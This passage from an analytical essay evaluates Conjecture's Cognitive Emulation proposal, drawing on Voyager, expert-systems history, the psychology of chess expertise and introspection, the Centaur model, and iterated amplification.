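Conjecture gave three reasons for creating a language instead of adding a library to an existing one. Popular languages have accumulated decades of complexity, they make features like rollback painful to write, and the company wanted to be free to invent new features. CTAC was still an early proof of concept, and its designers thought they might later need a typed effect system, in which each program declares what it may do to the outside world. Coq's developers had already moved in a similar direction. *Ltac2*, from the prover now called Rocq, describes a successor to Ltac that adds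 types and fixes its defects. For a bounded system, typed effects could matter more than any of the new keywords. If a tactic's type stated that it could read files but not send messages, software could enforce that limit before the program ran, whatever the model inside it did.

### Voyager and the growth of a library

Horizontal scaling means covering more tasks of about the same difficulty. Conjecture took its example from Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it around GPT-4 and never changed the model's weights. Everything Voyager learned went into a library of short JavaScript programs, which they called skills. It learned a new skill as follows:

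1. GPT-4 proposes a task, given what the character is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks have succeeded or failed so far.
2. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, suggests roughly how to do it. The system uses the suggestion and the latest reports from the game to find the five most relevant skills in the library.
3. GPT-4 reads those skills and writes a program for the task, which can call them.
4. The system runs the program. If something goes wrong, GPT-4 sees the error messages and reports such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks", and revises the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system moves on to another task.
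5. Another instance of GPT-4 acts as critic and judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the program goes into the library.

GPT-3.5 writes a description of each skill to make it easy to find later, and the system converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Descriptions with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a search for ways to fight a spider can turn up a program for fighting zombies.

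Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. Wang and colleagues first reported that this was 3.3 times as many as earlier methods collected, but lowered the figure to 3.1 in the journal version of *Voyager* (Wang et al., 2024). Voyager made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, and diamond tools in one. Without the library, it never made diamond tools and tended to stop finding new items in the later stages.

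Wang and colleagues also put the character into a new world with no possessions and set it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average depending on the task. Without the library it still succeeded in 11, but took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, the program Leahy worried about in 2023, succeeded in none without Voyager's library and four with it. The skills were therefore reusable, even by another system, but they mostly saved time on things GPT-4 could work out without them.

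Conjecture thought a system like this could gain abilities "in a way that humans can understand and control", without a more powerful model underneath. Another of the Minecraft experiments counts against the idea that it wouldn't need a more powerful model. When Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the writer of the programs, the GPT-4 version found 5.7 times as many items. People could read the skills, but an opaque model wrote them, and replacing that model changed what the system could learn. Someone who had read every program in the library couldn't have predicted the size of the change.

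The critic is opaque too. It was useful, since removing it cut the number of items found by 73%, but it sometimes failed to recognise success. For instance, it might not accept spider string, which spiders drop when they die, as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. Mistaking failure for success would do more damage, because a faulty skill would enter the library and later skills could call it.

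Conjecture criticised the library for a different reason. It approved of skills such as `craftChest` and `mineCoalOre`, but the same run had also produced `catchFiveFishSafely`, `mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`. A good programmer would write one mining skill and let the user specify the ore, tool and quantity. GPT-4 wrote these even though Voyager had instructed it to make its functions generic and reusable. The duplicates are a safety problem because a reviewer has to check nearly the same logic repeatedly, and correcting one copy doesn't correct the others. Reviewing a library of 2,000 skills at ten minutes each would take more than eight working weeks.

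The company proposed that people could review a program before it runs, monitor and pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards. It also wanted to revive older measures of complexity, such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. A program that runs straight through has a score of 1, and each "if" adds another path. This would catch some badly organised code, but it doesn't measure the complexity inside a model, so a tactic consisting of the single line `$do("run my company")` would also score 1, the lowest possible.

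Leahy and Alfour imagined a version of Voyager that could use a keyboard and mouse on an ordinary computer. They admitted it would be quite unsafe by default, with no limit on what it might learn, but thought it would take little to make it manageable because people could read its programs. That seems optimistic, because a system that writes its own programs for an open-ended computer has no fixed set of outcomes, unlike Edwards's game, where the code allows only two for each guess. Reviewers would have to work out the possible effects of every new skill, alone and in combination with the others.

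By the time of the roadmap, Voyager was more than a year old. It ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and couldn't see the game, so Wang and colleagues needed people to correct the shapes of its more complicated buildings. *VoyagerVision* (2025) keeps the task-setter, the program-writer, the critic and the growing library, and investigates what such an agent gains from visual information. Extending what the agent can perceive is a separate matter from keeping the library tidy enough for people to review.

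### An illustration: checking a medical claim

Conjecture never published a CoEm for a serious task, so the following example is invented. It shows how someone might build one with the methods of the first three phases. The task is to check whether a paper supports the claim that a drug halves the risk of stroke in people over 65.

| Step | Done by | Opaque computation that remains |
|---|---|---|
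| 1. Fetch the paper and look for a retraction notice | Ordinary code | None |
| 2. Restate the claim as a group of patients, a treatment, a comparison, an outcome and a size of effect | Model | How it interprets vague wording |
| 3. Confirm or correct the restatement | Person | The person's judgement |
| 4. Find the matching results and copy the numbers | Model | Why it chose those results and what it overlooked |
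| 5. Check that the copied numbers appear in the paper | Ordinary code | None |
| 6. Calculate the effect and its uncertainty, and apply a fixed rule for the verdict | Ordinary code | None |
| 7. List weaknesses in the trial, such as patients who dropped out | Model | What it counts as a weakness |
| 8. Decide whether the weaknesses matter, and approve or reject the verdict | Person | The person's judgement |

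Suppose the trial gave 2,000 people the drug and 2,000 a placebo. If *a* of the *n*₁ people on the drug had a stroke, and *b* of the *n*₂ people on the placebo, the program in step 6 calculates the risk ratio

RR = (*a*/*n*₁) / (*b*/*n*₂)

and an approximate 95% range, which runs from RR/*k* to RR × *k*, where

*k* = e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)).

In the whole trial, 20 people on the drug and 40 on the placebo had strokes. The ratio is 0.5, with a range of about 0.29 to 0.85, so the drug appears to halve the risk. But the claim is about people over 65, and among them 12 of 800 people on the drug and 16 of 800 on the placebo had strokes. That ratio is 0.75, with a range of about 0.36 to 1.58. This is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm, so the paper doesn't settle the question.

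Suppose the model in step 4 copies the figures for the whole trial, perhaps because they come first in the abstract. Step 5 passes them because they appear in the paper. Step 6 does its arithmetic correctly and returns "supported". The answer would be wrong even if the other seven steps worked as intended. The chance of such an error grows with the number of steps.

The reviewer in step 8 is more likely to notice this than a chatbot user would be, because the record shows which table the numbers came from. A reviewer who sees the heading "all participants" beside a claim about people over 65 can find the mistake in seconds. It is much harder to notice a table that the model never mentioned. To be sure that step 4 missed nothing, the reviewer would have to read the paper, and the system would then save very little work.

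Builders could add a model call that checks only whether the chosen table is limited to people over 65. A narrow check is easier to test than a broad one, though it adds another opaque step. They could also test step 4 for leaks by replacing a famous journal's name with an obscure one and seeing whether the copied numbers change. A change would reveal a leak, but unchanged numbers would show only that this particular replacement had no effect.

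### Teaching a model one thing at a time

Better code around step 4 can't reveal what the model in that step has learned. Conjecture's fourth phase dealt with the models themselves. Vertical scaling means making individual parts capable of harder work, and Conjecture thought tactics were poorly suited to some of that work. Writing style is hard to put into code, some automations must run too quickly for a long series of steps, and a model should know certain facts whenever it does other tasks.

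Developers normally add such abilities by training a model on a lot of data and measuring whether its scores rise. Conjecture wanted "deliberate teaching", in which the builders would add a piece of knowledge, check whether and how the model had absorbed it, look for effects on its other knowledge, and undo the change if they found an unwanted one. Suppose a hospital teaches a model that patients with kidney disease should get half the usual dose of a certain drug. The model should then halve the dose for those patients without changing the dose for patients with liver disease or the doses of other drugs. If the change affects either, the hospital restores the earlier version and teaches the rule differently.

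Teaching a model 1,000 facts creates 499,500 pairs of facts that could interact, not counting larger combinations or anything the model already knew. Builders can test only a small sample of these, so they need a theory that predicts which interactions are likely. Conjecture's stated goal was to predict how a model would generalise from what it was taught, and to prevent it from picking up unwanted knowledge, such as human psychology from the comments that programmers leave in their code. The company thought it knew "how to get all the way", but it published no experiment in which it made such a prediction and tested it.

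Deliberate teaching also can't account for what a model learned beforehand. Leahy and Alfour therefore imagined "empty language models", which developers would first train on patterns rather than facts. Developers would then add only the facts an application needs and record each one's source. They would also record what the model had generalised from each addition, which Conjecture called "cognitive provenance". An empty model for checking medical papers might be able to follow an argument and read a table without knowing any chemistry or how to deceive a reviewer.

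It isn't clear that anyone could separate patterns from facts so neatly. A model that has learned how people use the word "because" has probably also learned a lot about what causes what. A statistician would see "larger trials usually give more precise answers" as a pattern, while a student would see it as a fact. Leahy and Alfour didn't give a rule for sorting such cases, or describe training data that would contain one kind of knowledge without the other.

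Conjecture said that a true empty language model was too expensive to pursue, and worked on finetuning existing models instead. A finetuned model keeps most of what it learned in its original training, so this research could at best show what the company had added. Removing knowledge is also hard. A reader of the roadmap who had been experimenting with this reported that he could "almost" get a small Google model to forget who Michael Jordan was.

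### The fifth phase

Cognitive emulation comes last and has the least technical detail. Leahy and Alfour's main example is mathematicians' proof-finding techniques, many of which are passed on by word of mouth. One of the better documented is forcing, which set theorists use to show that the standard axioms can't settle a question. Mathematicians can learn how forcing works from a textbook, but experienced ones also have a sense of when to try it. Conjecture said a major milestone would be to distil such intuitions into a form that programmers could reuse in cognitive software at scale. It pictured experts doing this through a long exchange with the system, and coming to understand their own subject better by teaching it.

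The company didn't say what a distilled intuition would look like as a program, how an expert would check it, or which technique it would try first. It described the database behind Tactics in more detail than it did any piece of human reasoning.

The first four phases don't depend on human reasoning. A tactic could arrange a school timetable by trying ten million combinations, much as Deep Blue searched through chess positions, and every line of its code could still be readable. Someone could therefore complete all four phases and have well-made, inspectable software that was not a cognitive emulation. In August 2025 Conjecture was still calling Tactics "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" on its product page and looking for partners to use it. Leahy and Alfour had written in the roadmap that they had a lot to say about what human cognition is and how to reproduce it, but that it would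 have to wait for another day.

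## Is enough known about human thinking to reproduce it?

Psychologists began turning human reasoning into computer programs in the 1950s, so Leahy and Alfour had plenty of earlier work to draw on for their fifth phase. Much of it was about chess, the game Conjecture used to explain its goal. Researchers probably know more about how people choose chess moves than about any other difficult intellectual work. If nobody can explain a chess master's skill, a scientist's will be even harder to explain.

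### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud while they chose a move, and found no clear difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters considered better moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot also found that masters could look at an unfamiliar position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory.

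In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master put 16 on the right squares after one look, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces randomly, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

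The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and remembered each group as a single item. Someone who can hold five items in mind can remember 20 pieces if each item is a group of four. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory test as the start of a new chunk.

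Three players is a very small sample, but later experiments supported the main idea while changing some details. Researchers commonly estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Computer-based experiments found that masters used fewer and larger chunks than Chase and Simon had thought, some with as many as 15 pieces. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon combined the results of many studies and found that experts keep a slight advantage even on random boards. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* attributes this to small familiar patterns that occur by chance in random positions.

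Recalling a position and finding a good move in it are different skills, but Chase and Simon thought they were closely connected, because a player who recognises a pattern also recalls what to do about it. In their view, years of practice replace slow, conscious deduction with fast perception that is "probably unavailable to conscious introspection". Masters still calculate, starting from the moves that perception brings to mind, and even grandmasters make more mistakes when they have less time to calculate.

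One reader of the February post had reached much the same view from his own games. His rating was about 1400, which is ordinary club level, and he said he calculated no deeper than he had as a beginner. He had improved by solving puzzles and playing a great many games, until good moves simply looked good to him. He could sometimes justify such a move afterwards, but he couldn't put the intuition into words that would let somebody else play as he did. AlphaZero, he thought, played chess the way he did, because it also combined an opaque sense of what looks good with a simple search. (The resemblance is loose, since AlphaZero's search covered tens of thousands of positions a second.)

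This makes chess an awkward example for Conjecture. A program that was good at chess for human reasons would need a modest search and a huge store of patterns, and programmers can easily write only the search. They could train a network to recognise the patterns and mark it as opaque, as Conjecture's rules allow, but the network would then supply most of the skill that separates a master from a beginner. Alternatively, they could identify the patterns and write them out. The writing alone would take one person about four years, at ten minutes for each of 50,000 patterns.

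### Asking the experts

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words. For example, someone who rides a bicycle well usually can't explain how they keep their balance. A CoEm builder is worse off if experts confidently give wrong explanations, because the cyclist at least notices that the explanation is missing.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected evidence that people often misreport how they reached an answer. In one experiment from 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within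 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought of it, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before he showed them the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one hadn't.

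Nisbett and Wilson found something similar with ordinary choices. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Learning the related pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mother used it.

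Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own thinking mostly by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. Their explanations are right when the real cause is a plausible one. Critics replied that this went too far, and a reanalysis of an experiment by Nisbett and another colleague found that people did have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

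If a doctor explains a diagnosis in six steps, the builders of a CoEm who write those steps down may be recording a plausible theory of the doctor's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. A system built on that theory could still produce good diagnoses, but there would be less reason to believe that it reasons as the doctor does and will make the same kinds of mistakes.

Expert systems were the largest attempt to build software from what experts could put into words. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, had several hundred rules. Under one rule, a certain stain and shape, plus growth without oxygen, counted as suggestive evidence that an organism belonged to the genus *Bacteroides*. In a blind comparison, specialists rated MYCIN's recommendations at least as highly as those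 of Stanford's doctors. Its reasoning was also easy to read, because it could list the rules it had used.

William Clancey, a computer scientist who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, found that they left out much of the reasoning. For example, one rule told the program not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Doctors avoid it because it can permanently stain developing teeth, but the program didn't contain that fact. A doctor who knew the reason might make an exception if a child's life was in danger, but MYCIN had no basis for doing so. The rule was fully readable, yet it reproduced the doctor's usual decision without the thinking behind it.

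Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, said its main bottleneck was the slow work of getting knowledge out of experts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought the problem was deeper. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that beginners follow rules and experts mostly don't, so an expert who has to state rules gives the ones beginners learn. Chase and Simon's account of chess fits this fairly well, though it leaves open whether someone else could discover the patterns the expert can't describe.

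In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set from what a plant pathologist told them, and a program derived the other from several hundred diagnosed plants. The derived rules were just as readable and made far fewer mistakes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable software, but less so for cognitive emulation, because the program had learned which symptoms go with which disease, not how the pathologist thought.

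### Reasoning that people can report

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had more success with problems that people solve slowly. Instead of asking people to explain themselves afterwards, they recorded what people said while they worked. One of their favourite puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A solver might proceed like this:

1. The right-hand column is D + D = 10, so T is 0 and the solver carries 1.
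2. The next column is L + L + 1. Doubling a number and adding 1 always gives an odd number, so R is odd.
3. In the left-hand column, 5 plus G, plus any carry, makes R. G is at least 1, so R is 7 or 9.
4. In the second column from the left, O plus E, plus any carry, ends in O again. E must therefore be 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9 and R is 7.

Newell and Simon compared transcripts like this, including the solver's wrong turns, with a program's steps. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they described people as searching through a space of possible states, guided by rules of thumb about what to try next. Their programs could follow a particular person's path through a puzzle quite closely. This is about as near as anyone has come to what Leahy and Alfour mean by logical emulation.

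K. Anders Ericsson and Simon later defended the method against Nisbett and Wilson. They argued that people can report what they currently have in mind, as long as nobody asks them to explain it, and that reports become unreliable when people have to reconstruct their thinking. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats the dispute as typical of psychology's polarised views on introspection, but the evidence on each side is mostly about different kinds of thinking, and Simon, who worked on both, saw no contradiction between them. In the letter puzzle, each intermediate result passes through the solver's attention and can be spoken, whereas recognising a pattern on a chessboard takes a moment and has no intermediate results to report.

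Newell, the psychologist John Anderson and others later built cognitive architectures, which are programs meant to represent the fixed machinery of the mind. Researchers add knowledge for a particular task and compare the program's behaviour with people's. In Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, rules of the form "if this is the situation, consider doing that" propose possible actions, and other rules rank them. If the rules don't settle the matter, Soar treats deciding what to do as a smaller problem, solves it, and stores the solution as a new rule for reuse.

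Anderson's architecture, ACT-R, makes detailed predictions about time and error. It has separate modules for vision, memory, movement and goals, and carries out one rule about every 50 milliseconds. Each fact in memory has an activation, which in the simplest case is

*A* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^(−0.5)),

where *t*ⱼ is the number of seconds since the *j*th time the person used the fact. The time needed to recall it is proportional to e^(−*A*). If someone saw a telephone number once, 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1. If they also saw it 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.3, and ACT-R predicts that recall will take a third as long.

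Researchers have used equations of this kind to model how people memorise lists, do mental arithmetic, search menus and steer a car while dialling a phone. Anderson's group also used its models of how students solve algebra problems to build tutoring software that schools have adopted. Soar has been more useful for building agents, including simulated pilots for military exercises. All these models have readable parts and some human limits, and would be the obvious components for a CoEm.

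However, the architecture supplies only general mechanisms. A researcher who wants ACT-R to do algebra has to work out the rules that students use, and nothing in the architecture provides the 50,000 patterns a chess master knows. Researchers also tend to build a new model for each experiment and adjust its parameters to fit the results. Popov (2023), who studies memory, calls such models little more than proofs of concept. He thinks a theory of memory should convince us only when it can precisely predict, without readjustment, what individuals will do in any new memory task. No existing theory comes close to that standard, even though memory is one of the best understood parts of the mind.

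### What chess programs learned from people, and without them

A neural network might learn experts' patterns from what they do, even if they can't describe those patterns. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the chess program Maia. They used the same type of network as AlphaZero but trained it on millions of online games to predict the move a person would make, not the move most likely to win. They made nine versions for different skill levels. Each predicted roughly half the moves of players at its level, often including their mistakes, which was more than conventional chess programs predicted. A later system, Maia-2, covers all the levels with one network.

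The chess model Maia chose its moves without looking ahead, and adding a search made its predictions of human moves worse. That fits the idea that people mostly play the moves that look right to them, at least in fast online games. But Maia doesn't show what those players saw in a position, because the patterns it learned are in the weights of a network. It plays more like a human than AlphaZero does, but it is no easier to understand.

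Thomas McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned without seeing any human games. They recorded the network's activity for many positions and tried to predict concepts from it, such as which side has more material or how safe a king is. A weighted sum of the network's internal values predicted many of these concepts well, and the predictions improved as AlphaZero's training went on. Some human chess concepts therefore seem useful enough that a very different learner acquires them too. The result doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses the concepts as people do, because a network can contain information that has little effect on its choice of move.

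Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, in work released as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They searched the network for patterns of activity that distinguished the moves it chose from inferior ones, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters studied positions illustrating these ideas and then did better on new positions of the same kind. With only four players, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the ideas and how much from practice. The grandmasters learned from example positions, as chess players usually do, and not from written definitions. An opaque system can therefore teach an expert something without anyone putting it into words, but this doesn't give CoEm builders a component they can read.

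### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to copy human behaviour is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments (Binz, Akata et al., 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). Its training data, Psych-101, consists of 160 experiments rewritten as plain text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. A typical transcript explains the task and then lists everything one participant saw and chose.

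They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They left its weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. During training they penalised the model only for errors in predicting human choices, so it was not trained to predict the text of the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it with the same −ln *p* penalty that developers use to train language models, where *p* is now the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice:

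| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with a new structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Lower penalties are better, and a penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, using a geometric average, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. When it played through whole tasks by itself, it also produced a similar mix of strategies to people in the tasks the researchers examined. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports "up to 64% accuracy" across the experiments, but that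 is a different number and comes from a single study, in which Centaur and human participants both predicted people much better than they predicted artificial players.

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics accept that it predicts human choices well but mostly dispute whether that makes it a model of thinking.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on tasks where people have well-known limits. According to ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), which quotes a report in *Science*, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It could also be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. These results matter more for CoEm than the average scores. Binz and colleagues had trained the model on millions of human choices, but it still lacked one of the most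 familiar human limits, presumably because Llama can easily copy 256 digits and little in the training discouraged this. The preprint *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even if the model behaved like a person in such tests, it isn't clear what psychologists would learn from it.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested what Centaur's predictions depend on. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and removed the information a person would need. In one condition they deleted the instructions, in another they replaced them with a command to always press J, and in the harshest they deleted everything except the list of keys the participant had pressed. Centaur did worse in every condition than with the full text. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of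 the four when it had only the key presses.

The order to press J is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transcript still contained the earlier choices of participants who had never received the order and often pressed other keys. A good predictor would therefore predict that they would keep ignoring it. The condition with only key presses avoids this problem. Centaur had no information about the task in that condition, so it must have relied on regularities in the sequence, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. For those two tasks, at least, beating the specialised models is not evidence that Centaur captured how people think about the task.

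Liu and Ding don't conclude that the whole approach is invalid. Ding told Live Science that researchers need to distinguish performing well from "performing well for the right reasons", which is almost the same distinction Conjecture makes. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said that four tasks don't refute the programme but do shift the burden of proof.

Critics have also questioned whether training on human choices was necessary. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examined the two-step task, which psychologists designed to separate two ways of learning. The player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet, and may find treasure there. Suppose the first ship makes a rare trip to the second planet and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will pick the first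 ship again, while one who keeps track of where the ships usually go will switch to the second. Most people mix the two approaches.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task but didn't train them on people's choices in it. These models predicted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. Models without this training could also closely match human brain activity, which weakens another piece of Binz and colleagues' evidence. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring a human-like process from human-like results the "ascription fallacy". Centaur may still work like a person, but their experiments show that its scores can't settle the question. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the related point that the same method could model almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not a mind produced them.

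Centaur may still be useful to people who want readable models. In a case study, its developers used an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what participants were doing, and it suggested that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The developers turned this into a formula and scored it with a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

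They then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the score fell to 71.7. The new formula was readable and predicted people's choices as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights.

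This is a practical way to find parts of a CoEm, because the opaque model is needed only during development and the finished component is a few lines of arithmetic. It doesn't prove that people compute a weighted average, since another process might produce the same choices. The method also worked on a task with two options and eight ratings, whereas a scientist deciding what to study next doesn't have a list of options, and nobody has 10 million examples of that decision in a standard format.

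### The missing account of research

Conjecture wanted CoEms to help with alignment research, so it would need to reproduce the work of researchers. Scientists' own accounts explain little about how they do that work. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that the solution to a problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, and that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead to it. Other scientists and artists describe similar experiences. These are anecdotes, and people may remember the dramatic cases best, but they suggest that some important steps wouldn't appear in a transcript even if a researcher thought aloud all day.

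Simon believed that scientific discovery was ordinary problem-solving and that programs could reproduce it. He, Pat Langley and others built BACON, a program that rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion from data. But the researchers had given it the relevant quantities, the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods, whereas Kepler spent years working out which quantities to compare.

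KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described in 1988, came closer to real research. They used a historian's reconstruction of Hans Krebs's laboratory notebooks to model how he discovered the chemical cycle by which the liver makes urea. The program proposed experiments, formed expectations about the results and investigated surprising ones. Its path resembled Krebs's in many respects, which is good evidence that explicit rules can describe some of a scientist's strategy. But Kulkarni and Simon knew which discovery the program had to reach and supplied the chemistry it needed, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the same rules would have predicted what Krebs or anyone else did on another project.

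A proper test would require predicting what scientists will do. Researchers might record a group of scientists as they choose experiments, write down the steps they seem to follow, and use those steps to predict their choices on a project that hasn't begun. They would also need to intervene, as Maier did with his swinging cord. If, according to the account, a scientist dropped a hypothesis because of one graph, then hiding that graph from similar scientists should make them less likely to drop it. An account that passed many such tests would give builders some reason to say that their system did research as people do.

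Conjecture could aim only for a system whose steps a person could follow, whether or not people think that way. Leahy's argument from laptop engineering, in which people explained each part of the design to one another, actually supports this weaker version. A chess program of this kind could let an opaque network suggest a move, then justify it with a few lines of play that a master could check. Builders would need to know much less psychology, but they would lose a good part of Conjecture's safety argument, because the familiar mistakes people make come from how they think. A master may overlook a strong move because it doesn't fit any pattern he knows, while a program that finds moves differently will overlook different ones.

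The best explicit models for the stronger version cover list memory, letter puzzles, algebra lessons and choices between two products. Neither Conjecture nor the psychologists whose work it could use have published a tested account of the steps a good researcher takes to pick a problem, notice that an approach is failing or come up with a new idea.

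## Can hard problems be solved by combining small, checkable steps?

Nobody has written down how a good researcher thinks, but builders of a CoEm might not need a description of this if they could split research into pieces that ordinary thinking can handle. A model would solve each piece, and people could check it. Conjecture's design relies on this approach, called decomposition, throughout. Whether it works depends on how fast errors build up, who finds the right pieces, and whether people who understand every piece also understand the whole.

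### Amplification

The best-known version of the idea comes from Christiano, one of the people Leahy and Alfour credited. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method called iterated amplification. They meant it for tasks that people can neither do well nor judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transport network. A person gets the question and can put smaller questions to several copies of an AI. She might ask what each design would cost to build, which passengers it would serve badly and how often it would break down, and then weigh the replies. The method assumes that she and the copies together will do at least slightly better than one copy alone. Training then repeats a cycle:

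1. The person splits some questions, collects the AI's replies and combines them into answers, while the system records her decisions.
2. A second model learns from those records to imitate her, so that she doesn't have to handle every question herself.
3. The imitator and the copies of the AI answer many more questions together.
4. The AI learns to produce those answers by itself, in one go, and the next cycle starts with this better AI.

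At first the AI's replies are random, so it can learn only what the person can answer without help. Once it can answer those simple questions, she can answer a harder one by splitting it into simple ones for the AI, and the AI then learns to answer the harder ones too. If each question splits in two and the AI learns perfectly in every cycle, after 100 cycles it would imitate a tree of people who split one question into more than 10^30 small ones.

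Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. One is equivalent to a game where 64 people pass parcels, each always passing to the same neighbour and receiving from only one. The question of who has Anna's parcel after 13 passes splits into three smaller ones: who has it after six passes, who would have a parcel that started with that person after another six, and who receives it on the last pass. The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, without being given the correct answers to the hard questions. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

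A short hand-written algorithm did all the splitting in these experiments, and no person took part. Christiano and colleagues said that their results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They were optimistic because human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics that copies of one AI wouldn't have. They also pointed out that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because the AI can still learn from ten copies of itself that together do only 10% better than one.

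Amplification discards the steps after training, although they are what Conjecture most wanted to keep. The finished AI answers in one go, probably by some other method. Christiano and colleagues regarded this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. A CoEm would have that inefficiency on every question, because it would have to follow its steps each time it ran so that people could read them.

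### Ought's experiments with people

Ought wanted to find out whether people can split hard problems into small steps. It used "factored cognition" to mean the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each member sees only a small part of the task. Its chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, acknowledged that the early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research behind them. *Factored Cognition* lists Ought's projects, including several programs for dividing questions into trees and an experiment called Relay Programming.

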